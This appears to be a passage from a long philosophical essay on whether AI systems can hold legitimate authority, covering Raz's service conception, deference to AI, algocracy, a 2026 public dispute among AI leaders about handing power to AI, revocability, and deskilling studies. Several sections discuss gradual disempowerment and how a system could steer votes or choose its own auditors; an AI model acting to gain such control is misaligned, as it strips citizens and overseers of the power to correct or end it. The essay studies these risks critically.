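- Dependence: directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the subject.
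- Normal justification: she would conform to those reasons better by following the directives than by acting on her own judgement.
- Pre-emption: the directives replace her own weighing of those reasons and are not merely added to it.
- Independence: the matter is not one where deciding for herself is more important than deciding well.

The normal justification condition can hold for one person and fail for another. A doctor has authority over a patient who knows no medicine, because he is more likely to take the right drug if he follows her orders. She may have none over a patient who is a doctor himself. But Hershovitz points out that she could have it even if he knows slightly more than she does, because worry about his own illness might bias him. Authority doesn't always require expertise. Drivers need everyone to keep to the same side of the road, and a government can help them by settling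 which side to use, even if it knows nothing special about driving.

Raz defends pre-emption partly by arguing that the authority has already weighed the subject's reasons. If the subject adds the authority's verdict to her own assessment of the same reasons, she counts them twice, like the doctor in the model by Amin and colleagues. Raz compares a directive to a court judgment, after which the parties can no longer rely on the claims they brought to court.

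A directive can therefore bind people even when it is mistaken. Otherwise they would have to redo the authority's work each time before obeying. Raz makes a possible exception for clear mistakes, which need not be large. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he gives the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps only by a little. But a total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until somebody repeats the sum.

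### A tax system and a diagnostic system

Suppose a tax system gets 2 bills in 100 wrong, while people who calculate their own tax get 15 wrong. A diagnostic system errs in 4 cases in 100, doctors in 10, and patients far more often. They compare as follows:

| Condition | Tax system | Diagnostic system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Met if it applies the tax law to her income; not if designers built it to raise revenue | Met if it looks for what is wrong with her; not if an insurer built it to favour cheap diagnoses |
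| Normal justification | Met for most people, but not for a tax lawyer who errs in 1 case in 100 | Met for most patients, but not for those it serves worse than a doctor they could see instead |
| Pre-emption | She pays without recalculating the bill | She stops weighing her symptoms for herself |
| Independence | Met, since few lives go better for working out one's own tax | Met for the diagnosis, but often not for the treatment |

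A low error rate supports a claim to authority only if errors are measured against a standard that matches the subject's own reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, a 2019 presentation that applies Raz's theory to algorithms, Cyr asks what designers trained a system to optimise. He adds that programmers may encode the wrong rule or use data that covers people on public assistance but not those with private insurance. A system could therefore score well on its designers' test and still fail Raz's dependence condition.

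The relevant reasons can be unselfish or indirect. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who has no interest in slides may still have reason to obey, because she wants the club to run well. Likewise, a taxpayer who would rather keep her money has reason to pay her share toward public services.

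Greater accuracy cannot remove the limit that independence places on authority. Raz thinks people partly create their own lives through their choices of projects and relationships. A cancer patient might turn down surgery that would probably give her another year and choose a milder treatment that lets her finish a book. A system could predict her survival perfectly and still have no authority over that choice. But Raz's theory seems to give a good tax system, or whoever runs it, authority over most taxpayers.

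### Great weight instead of obedience

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, Himma (2007) denies that better guidance normally justifies pre-emption. He argues that if a patient can benefit from her doctor's knowledge by giving his advice great weight, she has no reason to also give up acting on her own judgement. He observes that many people with cancer or AIDS check their doctors' advice against recent research, often because a general physician can't keep up with it. These patients may nearly always follow the advice, but they haven't let it replace their judgement.

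In the diagnostic example, the two positions may differ little in practice. Under the break-even rule, a doctor who gives the system's answer the weight it deserves will follow it whenever she knows only that they disagree, as Raz would have her do. The positions differ when she has much stronger evidence, such as Meehl's broken leg. Himma would let her act on it. Raz could reply that the system's answer never excluded a fact the system didn't have.

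Himma's argument also assumes that people can give advice the right weight. Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues could not, even though they knew how accurate the AI was. Himma accepts that a person who can't competently second-guess an expert may do better to treat the expert's word as final, and says that only evidence can show how common such cases are. They will probably become more common as AI systems improve.

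*Against Deference to Authority* argues that even people who would gain by obeying have a better policy than Raz's exclusionary deference. They could develop a habit of obeying automatically and break it when something seems badly wrong. Raz justifies authority by its results, so if this habit has better results, the exclusionary reasons don't exist.

Whether the habit does better depends on how often people break it by mistake. Suppose a tax system produces 20 wrong bills in every 1,000, and 5 of them are absurd, such as a tax larger than the person's income. If people pay every bill, all 20 errors stand. If they refuse the absurd ones, 15 remain. But if they also refuse 10 correct bills that look strange, there are 25 mistakes in total. Raz's exception for clear mistakes would already cover most of the absurd bills, so the main disagreement is over whether people have a duty to pay the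 others or just a good habit of paying them.

### Being right without being the boss

A deeper objection is that someone can be right about what others should do without having any right to tell them to do it. Himma argues that even if it makes sense for a person to accept an expert's guidance, it doesn't follow that the expert has a right to rule her. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

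Suppose a man's neighbour is an excellent accountant. He would be foolish to ignore her corrections to his tax return, but he wouldn't wrong her by refusing an order to make them. Hershovitz argues in *The Role of Authority* that being able to play the role of an authority is not enough to have authority. A retired referee in the crowd may spot fouls better than the one on the pitch, but the players have no duty to stop if he blows a whistle.

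Estlund also thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. This objection is weaker for a narrow task with a measured record. If auditors have checked thousands of bills, it is hard to reasonably deny that the system calculates tax better than most people. But no such record could show who is best at deciding how much tax the rich should pay.

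Knowing better can contribute to authority when someone has to take charge. In one of Estlund's examples, a flight attendant gives orders after a crash so that passengers can help the injured. A passenger who refuses to accept her direction acts wrongly, and Estlund concludes that he is under her authority even though he never consented. An automated system that directs people out of a burning building might have similar authority, because it can detect which exits are clear and the crowd needs a single plan. There is no comparable need for a single plan when one patient chooses a treatment.

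Raz answered some of his critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). A common complaint was that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community could supply it. According to Kirby, the theory holds that consent and respect can at most tip the balance for a government that falls just short of the other conditions. Placani notes that Raz also allowed that the normal justification and independence conditions are not always sufficient for authority. He could therefore say that the neighbour's client has good reason to take her advice but is not under a duty every time she gives it.

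That reply makes the theory more plausible, but it also means better guidance alone doesn't establish authority. Hershovitz goes further and argues that the normal justification condition doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly holds that democratic authority depends partly on the moral quality of its procedures, whatever decisions they produce.

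### Knowing that the authority is legitimate

In the 2006 article Raz added that an authority must be knowable, because people can reliably benefit from its directives only if they can form reliable beliefs about who has authority. They don't have to investigate every authority they obey, as long as an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would show that the authority is legitimate.

For a tax system, part of that inquiry is easy. If auditors check 500 randomly chosen bills and find 10 errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between about 1% and 3.7%, far below the 15% rate at which people miscalculate their own tax. A taxpayer with unusual income would also need to know how often the system errs on returns like hers.

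Placani doubts that people can know as much as Raz requires. She argues that a good track record may give people reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without giving them reason to believe that it is. People may also have no common measure for comparing the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. And "right reason" can be too vague for anyone to tell whether a directive brought them closer to it.

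These doubts matter least for a diagnosis, which later tests can often confirm, and more for the cancer patient, who has to weigh a year of life against a finished book. The first doubt matters little to a patient who only wants to get well, because acting as if the hospital's system had authority would help her just as much as if it really had it. But an agency that wants to force people to comply needs actual authority, and a track record that makes obedience sensible doesn't prove that the agency has it.

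Kirby also finds that Raz seems in some places to require subjects to believe, on good grounds, that the authority meets the conditions, but implies elsewhere that they need not. If they must, a taxpayer who sincerely distrusts a well-tested system is not under its authority. Otherwise, she may have to obey an authority that her own judgement rejects. Raz's argument that obeying preserves a person's self-reliance would then fail, because it depends on her own judgement leading her to recognise the authority, much as it leads her to take advice or keep a promise.

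### When to believe a machine

The same dispute arises over belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what people should do with the output of an AI that is much better placed than they are to know the truth in some field. One answer, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the output should replace their reasons for and against a conclusion. The argument is that if the system is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinion will only make them less accurate.

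Lange rejects this for three reasons. People may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. They may also come to rely on systems that shape what they see and read, which makes it hard to notice when those systems mislead them. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained answer has nothing left to reason from if the answer turns out to be wrong. He proposes that people treat the output as strong evidence and combine it with their own. They should defer to a recognised system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

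- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a human or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees;
- they have independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In the Boston hospital, the better physician's disagreement with o1 would have been a reason to reconsider at admission, where the two were about equally accurate, but rarely at triage. The last exception covers "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account.

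Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but when no exception applies, people adopt the system's answer. His view is therefore closer to preemption with exceptions than to an ordinary weighing of evidence. That seems to be a strength, given how badly people weigh a machine's answers against their own.

The exceptions also give Lange a reason, independent of dignity or accountability, to keep a human arbiter. Somebody has to notice when a question is outside the system's field or an important fact is missing, and people who do this regularly are less likely to lose their skills. But this argument supports only arbiters who can recognise the exceptions, and most of the bail judges could not. Another program could also do some of this work, such as detecting patients unlike those in the validation data. A human is most useful when nobody has recorded the missing fact.

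Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect when an exception applies. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest. Even a system that met every requirement would have only theoretical authority, which is authority over what people should believe, not what they should do. For example, a patient could be irrational to doubt its diagnosis but would still have the right to decline the treatment.

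### Who holds the authority?

A red traffic light gives drivers a duty to stop, but the light has no authority over them. The duty comes from the legislature that told drivers to obey it. A system that calculates taxes could work the same way if a law makes its figure the amount people owe. The government would then be using the system to exercise its own authority, and the system's low error rate would be part of the government's case for doing so.

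Raz's four conditions do not require an authority to be human. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses his theory, uses "authority" in a sense wide enough to include institutions and AI. But it adds that legal authority always depends on a rule in some legal system that confers it. An AI tax system could therefore get every bill right and still have no legal authority until someone with the power to grant it did so.

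Other parts of Raz's theory are harder for present machines to satisfy. He says authorities impose duties by expressing an intention to do so, and on Kirby's reading, their commands must come from their own attempt to weigh the subject's reasons. People disagree about whether today's AI systems have intentions or weigh reasons in this sense. The philosopher Stephen Darwall sets a stricter test: having authority means having the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account. A machine that could calculate a bill but not take part in relationships of accountability would fail this test.

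Cyr gives a different reason for doubt, based on the two kinds of authority he distinguished in *Functional and Existential Authorities* (2015). A functional authority exists to get good results. For decisions he calls existential, whether the answer is right matters less than whether it is our own, or whether a responsible moral agent reached it after taking its meaning seriously. He thinks issues are functional or existential because of how people treat them, not by nature. A town could let a machine time its traffic lights but insist on naming its main square itself, even if the machine could predict which name residents would like best.

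For now, it makes sense to look for authority among the people who deploy the system. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that researchers have paid far more attention to whether automated decisions are fair than to what entitles the people in control to make them. Asking what entitles them also keeps officials from attributing to the machine an order that they chose to make binding. If a hospital's system wrongly sends a nurse home without pay, she can reasonably ask who gave it that power and who will reverse the decision.

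### People who may not decline

A patient who may be wrong to ignore an excellent diagnosis can usually still leave the hospital, but a taxpayer can't leave the tax system. The taxpayer has to pay whether or not she judges the calculation trustworthy, which weakens Raz's claim that people under authority remain self-reliant. The tax agency therefore owes her more evidence than a hospital owes a patient who is free to leave, including evidence about people in her position.

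Some people will also be forced to comply without being under authority in Raz's sense. He accepts that a government's authority varies from person to person and is narrower than governments claim. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he writes that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs. By the same reasoning, a tax lawyer who errs in 1 case in 100 needs no guidance from a system that errs in 2 in 100.

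The lawyer may have another reason to accept the system's bill. Suppose 50 taxpayers in 1,000 are as accurate as she is, and another 250 wrongly believe they are. If everybody accepts the system's figure, there are 20 errors. If only the real experts calculate their own tax, there are 19.5. If everyone who claims to be an expert does so, there are about 52. She could reasonably accept a rule without exceptions because it prevents other people's errors, even though it would not improve her own return. An agency with a cheap and reliable test of expertise could exempt her from the rule.

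Even legitimate authority doesn't require people to agree with its decisions. Raz holds that the law is concerned with how people act, not with what they think. A taxpayer who must pay the system's figure for now can still believe it is wrong and appeal, just as someone bound by a court's judgment can ask a higher court to overturn it.

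## Can a people governed by a better decision-maker still govern itself?

A taxpayer who can't leave the tax system can still vote for a party that promises to change it. People in a democracy put up with many decisions they dislike partly because they share control over who makes them and under what rules. They could lose much of that control under algocracy, in which algorithms make or effectively settle public decisions. But if the algorithms decided better than politicians do, it is less clear why people should want to keep that control.

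### The case for algocracy

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an extreme version of such a decision-maker, an "algocrat" that has read everything anyone has digitised, from Confucius to medical databases, and governs by its own judgement about justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want but decides for itself which of their wishes should count.

The argument for such a ruler is that laws can send people to prison or leave them without medical care, so people have a strong claim that whoever makes the laws should decide well. Suppose a parliament's health policy led to 2,000 more deaths a year than the algocrat's would. Defenders of parliament would have to explain to the families of those who died why keeping elections justified the deaths.

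Most objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, were written with human experts in mind. People disagree about who the experts are, experts may favour their own class, and giving them extra power seems to treat everyone else as inferior. Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that the common objections may not apply to AI. Lechterman explains that the objection from equality may fail because an AI ruler doesn't live among the people it rules or enjoy privileges at their expense, so obeying it places no citizen above another. He concludes that anyone who values democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to such a ruler once its technical faults were overcome.

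Defenders of democracy can dispute that a machine would get better results. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a large group can be far more reliable than its members. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. That beats a machine that is wrong 4% of the time. But voters often read the same news, so their errors may not be independent. If a shared falsehood lowers everyone's chance to 45% on one question in five, the majority will almost always be wrong on those questions and right only about 80% of the time overall.

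It would also be hard to show that the algocrat judges better, since auditors can't check its judgements about justice as they check tax bills. And a machine with no interests of its own could still serve someone else's, because somebody would have to build it, train it and own the computers it ran on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

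These doubts would weaken if the system had a long track record and an independent body ran it. So the philosophical replies have to work even against an algocrat that is accurate and transparent.

### Must citizens understand the system and take part?

The philosopher John Danaher raised the best-known objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that the legitimacy of public decisions depends on people being able to help make them and understand how they are made, and that algorithms threaten both. He doubted that people could either resist such systems or adapt to them without losing other things they value.

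Suppose, though, that a city allocates public housing by a published formula that gives points for overcrowding, illness and time on the waiting list. Anyone can check their score by hand, and the formula finds the neediest families more often than officials did. Danaher's worry about understanding no longer applies, but his worry about participation still does if a contractor wrote the formula and nobody asked residents how to weigh years of waiting against overcrowding or illness.

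Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. For example, a minister who hides her reasons may prevent citizens from voting her out for bad ones. To Volkov, algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so standards written for human rulers have less force against them. He concludes that opponents of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate.

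His point is strongest against an algocrat that nobody directs. When a housing department uses a formula, the officials who chose it still owe residents their reasons, whether or not a formula can have obligations.

### What a good algocrat would take away

Zsolt Kapelner rejects rule by algorithm because it places unacceptable constraints on our freedom, according to the summary by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts, however, that algorithms working without human supervision could produce better results than democracy, and he thinks the traditional objections fail, including the one that power must be justifiable to the public.

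An algocrat might forbid fewer things than a parliament does, so Kapelner's objection is stronger if freedom means, as Pettit holds, that nobody can take away a person's options at will. Citizens who could read every line of the algocrat's code but couldn't replace it would still lack this freedom. A parliament can take away options too, especially from people who are always outvoted, but its members know that voters can remove them. On this reading, the objection applies to any ruler that citizens can't remove, and has much less force against an algorithm that a parliament can repeal.

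Donahue objects that rule by AI would deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. When a country abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning, its people have done something together that they can be proud of. If an AI had abolished it, the law would be just as good, but the people would only have received it. Making the AI more transparent wouldn't answer this objection, and making it better at finding just laws would leave people even less to achieve.

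Other people may suffer while the voters work toward the achievement. If the algocrat would end slavery ten years sooner than the voters, people enslaved during those ten years could reasonably object to suffering for the sake of the nation's moral record. A democracy can avoid some of this conflict by using the machine as an adviser. If citizens hear the machine's case against an unjust law, debate it and repeal the law, they have still achieved something, perhaps sooner than they would have alone. Donahue's objection also seems to matter more for questions of justice than for the timing of traffic lights.

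Lechterman describes a related loss. Some philosophers argue that people would feel alienated from a world ruled by AI, even if it reliably served their interests, because its policies would not come from their own agency. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters and that many people might accept it in exchange for much less injustice. The size of the loss also depends on how much say people have now, since someone whose vote has never affected a housing rule may not feel that the current rules are hers.

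### Good decisions by the wrong people

Suppose a company gets hold of the city's housing records, works out who should have each flat more accurately than the city does, and hands out the keys. Even if every flat went to the right family, the company would have no right to allocate them. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often miss this point because they confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency.

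Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Such support wouldn't make rule by AI legitimate, just as doing well in polls wouldn't entitle a general to take over a country. Stone and Mittelstadt think the main philosophical theories of state legitimacy, which appeal to consent, public reason or democratic authorisation, also fit automated decisions poorly.

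The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about the power that algorithms give some people over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. The company with the keys does well on the first question and badly on the other two. Lazar also argues that people with this power owe explanations to the whole political community, because citizens need them to judge whether the power is being used properly. A family that doesn't get a flat wants to know why, while voters need to know how often that happens, to whom, and who set the points.

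### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about handing power to AI. On November 25, Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

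Other executives had already spoken against a handover, though they didn't name Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that we shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency, control and voice, that was "a terrible sales pitch".

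Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses "silent consensus" for a belief, widespread among AI developers, that AI is bound to take over from people in directing society. He attacked this belief in a Harvard lecture in October and published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November as his own view and not necessarily the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said people share the belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He replied that AI has displaced fewer workers than believers would have predicted. But he admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

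If Ball has described the belief correctly, it is a poor reason to hand over power, because a people that gives up power only because it sees no alternative is not exercising self-government in doing so.

Amodei replied to Axios the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a specific task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei thinks giving AI more freedom in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building different products.

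Amodei and Altman now take much the same position against government by AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" that month about a gradual handover. She adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

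Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the constitution that guides Claude, but the companies decide whether and how to use such advice. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might eventually have input into the constitution, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. In September, he said he was open to some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments.

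Lovely's complaint applies equally to Anthropic's rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could protect human control, but people would give up some of the better decisions a more capable system would make. If OpenAI alone chose the limits, the public would again have no say in that tradeoff.

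### When a task is also government

Amodei's distinction is clear enough in his own examples, where a self-driving car completes a task and a decision to ban human driving is an act of government. The distinction is harder to apply when the task is to divide something scarce among citizens.

Suppose a country has 100 donated livers a year and 200 patients who need one. Half of the patients will die within weeks without a transplant and would gain 6 years each from one. The other half are less ill and would gain 10 years each. The country could choose among these rules:

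| Rule | Years of life gained | Urgent patients who get a liver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sickest first | 600 | 100 |
| Half to each group | 800 | 50 |
| Most years gained | 1,000 | 0 |

An AI system might predict these figures perfectly, but no prediction can show which rule is right. The system is completing a task if it matches livers to patients under a rule parliament chose, but it is governing if it chooses the rule itself. Someone watching a single operation couldn't tell which was happening, because the same patient might get the same liver either way.

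Life-critical decisions fall on both sides of this boundary. People broadly agree on what a good driver should do about braking for a pedestrian, but they don't agree on how to choose who gets a liver.

Even after parliament has chosen a rule, the system may have to fill gaps in it. Suppose parliament chooses "most years gained" without saying whether a year in poor health counts as much as a healthy one. One patient would gain 10 years in poor health and another 7 in good health. The first should get the liver only if a year in poor health is worth more than 0.7 of a healthy year. Somebody has to decide how much a year in poor health is worth, and if the system or its programmers do so, parliament may never find out. Over thousands of operations, their choice becomes the country's policy on how much the lives of chronically ill people count.

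The same thing can happen in welfare, where a threshold determines how many people the agency wrongly refuses in order to avoid wrongly paying others. Amodei's distinction therefore holds only if the people running the system look for hidden choices like these and send them back to someone the public can vote out. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. Those systems would also be governing, unless people chose the criteria and could change them.

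### Refusing alone and refusing together

A patient can decline a liver, but she can't reasonably insist that a doctor, rather than the system, rank her. Her refusal would help her only if the doctor ranked her higher, and that would be unfair to the patient who lost a liver as a result. In such a case, citizens' shared power to refuse the system is worth protecting, rather than each patient's power to refuse it alone.

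A woman who votes against a tax still has to pay it, but that doesn't mean she lives under a dictator. If every citizen could veto every law, there would be almost no laws. With only 1,000 citizens, each with an independent 1% chance of vetoing any given proposal, only about one proposal in 23,000 would pass.

A majority may bind the patient to an algorithm for the same reasons, provided that the majority can set the algorithm's goals, inspect it, amend it and end it. If the majority couldn't inspect the liver system, it wouldn't know whether the system followed the rule the majority had chosen. If it couldn't amend or end the system, the patient would be living under an earlier majority's choices and could do nothing to reverse them.

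She has no veto, only one vote among millions, and institutions can make that small share of control count for more or less. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both AI companies and national governments, that could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. This would let people refuse collectively in a way that no existing vote allows. But if the assembly had 1,000 members drawn at random from 8 billion people, each person's chance of a seat would be 1 in 8 million. People in general would have more control over AI, but almost none of them would take part in exercising it.

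### What does a majority owe the minority?

Some people will be in the minority because they disagree with the system's goals. A voter who wanted "sickest first" and lost deserves the reasons for the decision, figures on its effects, and a fair chance to win next time. The majority must not use the system to take that chance away, for instance by letting it decide who may vote or what people may publish about the system.

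Others may have voted for the system and still find that it serves them badly. In the earlier example, a system is wrong in 15% of cases for a tenth of people and 2.8% for the rest. Among 100,000 claimants, sending the badly served 10,000 to human officials who are wrong in 10% of cases would prevent 500 errors. If each official decision cost $50 more, this would cost $500,000, or $1,000 for each error prevented, which is much less than the $13,000 in benefits that an error can cost a claimant. But nine voters in ten would gain nothing from the spending, and they could vote against it every year.

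Another election won't help people in that position. They need a government that publishes error rates for groups like theirs, and a court that can order the government to correct a large and easily avoidable disadvantage. These protections limit what the majority can do without giving anyone a veto over the system.

The majority could also exempt some dissenters. If a claimant has a religious objection to being judged by a machine, and an official can decide her case without much burden on others, the majority has no good reason to refuse. It would have a good reason in the liver case, because an exemption could move the objector ahead of another patient.

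### When self-government is only nominal

A people can delegate a great deal and still govern itself. The UK government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England decides which interest rate will meet it. Most voters couldn't say whether the rate should be 4% or 4.25%, but they can elect a government that changes the target, and parliament can change the law that gives the Bank its powers.

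Citizens could delegate most inspection of an AI system in a similar way. Hardly any of them could audit it themselves, so they would have to rely on experts or other AI systems. This is compatible with self-government if a body they can replace chooses the auditors. If the system chose its own auditors, it would control what citizens know about it. Citizens can also leave routine amendments, such as updates to the liver system's survival estimates, to engineers or the system itself, as long as someone checks that the amendments don't change the rule.

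Goals are harder to delegate. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed that each citizen train a personal bot, which would negotiate laws with other people's bots and could replace politicians. In Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", a central system would infer what people want from their purchases, travel and searches. Lechterman objects that what people do online may reveal their vices more than their values, and that both schemes leave out public debate, through which people find out what they think. A system using last year's data would miss that a voter changed her mind this morning after talking to a neighbour. If these tools advised a parliament instead of replacing it, it could still learn things from them that it doesn't learn from elections.

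People can also lose control of the goals while voting on every one of them. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, which rank the rules for allocating livers as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sickest first | Most years gained | Longest wait |
| B | Most years gained | Longest wait | Sickest first |
| C | Longest wait | Sickest first | Most years gained |

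Suppose voters are choosing a rule for prioritizing patients. Two-thirds prefer "sickest first" to "most years gained", two-thirds prefer "most years gained" to "longest wait", and two-thirds prefer "longest wait" to "sickest first". If they vote on two rules and then match the winner against the third, the third always wins. A system that sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even if people vote freely and the votes are counted honestly. Human committee chairs can do this too, but a system that predicted voters' preferences accurately could do it far more often. Citizens who let a system draft their options should keep the power to add options and change the order of the votes.

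The most important power for them to keep is the power to end the system, because they could use it to recover the others. A majority might vote to give it up anyway, perhaps because the algocrat's record was so good. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom can't require letting a person sell himself into slavery, and a similar argument applies here. The vote itself would be democratic, but it would bind the people who voted against it and everyone born afterwards, and none of them could reverse it.

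One test for all of these powers is whether the system would act differently if most citizens changed their minds, even if it disagreed with them. By that test, citizens can lose self-government in all but name without ever voting to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people's work and judgement, that need weakens, and explicit controls such as voting can weaken with it. A state that gets 90% of its revenue from taxing wages can't ignore workers for long. If 90% came from taxing AI companies instead, citizens could still elect a government that promised to change the liver rule, but that government would have more reason to listen to the companies.

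## Can control that has been handed over be taken back?

A government elected to end the liver system would need people who could run a transplant service without it. Revocability is the practical ability to take back a delegated power without losses people would find unacceptable, and it can disappear while the legal right remains. Suppose a hospital may cancel its diagnostic system at a month's notice. In the first year, the hospital has 40 doctors who until recently diagnosed patients themselves. Fifteen years later, most of them have retired, and their successors have only checked the system's answers. The pharmacy and the insurers have built their own software around its output, and nobody on the staff can tell whether its diagnoses are still good. The hospital can still cancel at a month's notice, but training doctors to work without the system would take years.

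### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

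This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of advanced growths did not decline significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had really lost skill.

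Lack of practice is also a poor explanation. In the second period the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so they had nearly as much unaided practice as before. On days when they had AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found alone before AI was introduced. Either these patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with help. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused. If so, they might recover faster than if they had forgotten a skill.

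A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, though the margin of error allows for a fall of about 5 points. The seven inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Afterwards, once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, they were no better or worse than at the start. But the trial had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later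 performance among doctors who trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and Budzyń and colleagues cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much of it had weakened pilots' manual flying. They did so in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents in the same journal, where they also called their own study hypothesis-generating. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a model of forgetting to data from four fields and estimates that practised movements such as those in flying fade slowly, while recently learned exam knowledge fades fast. However, the model assumes that the whole Polish decline was forgetting, so it can't show that forgetting caused the decline.

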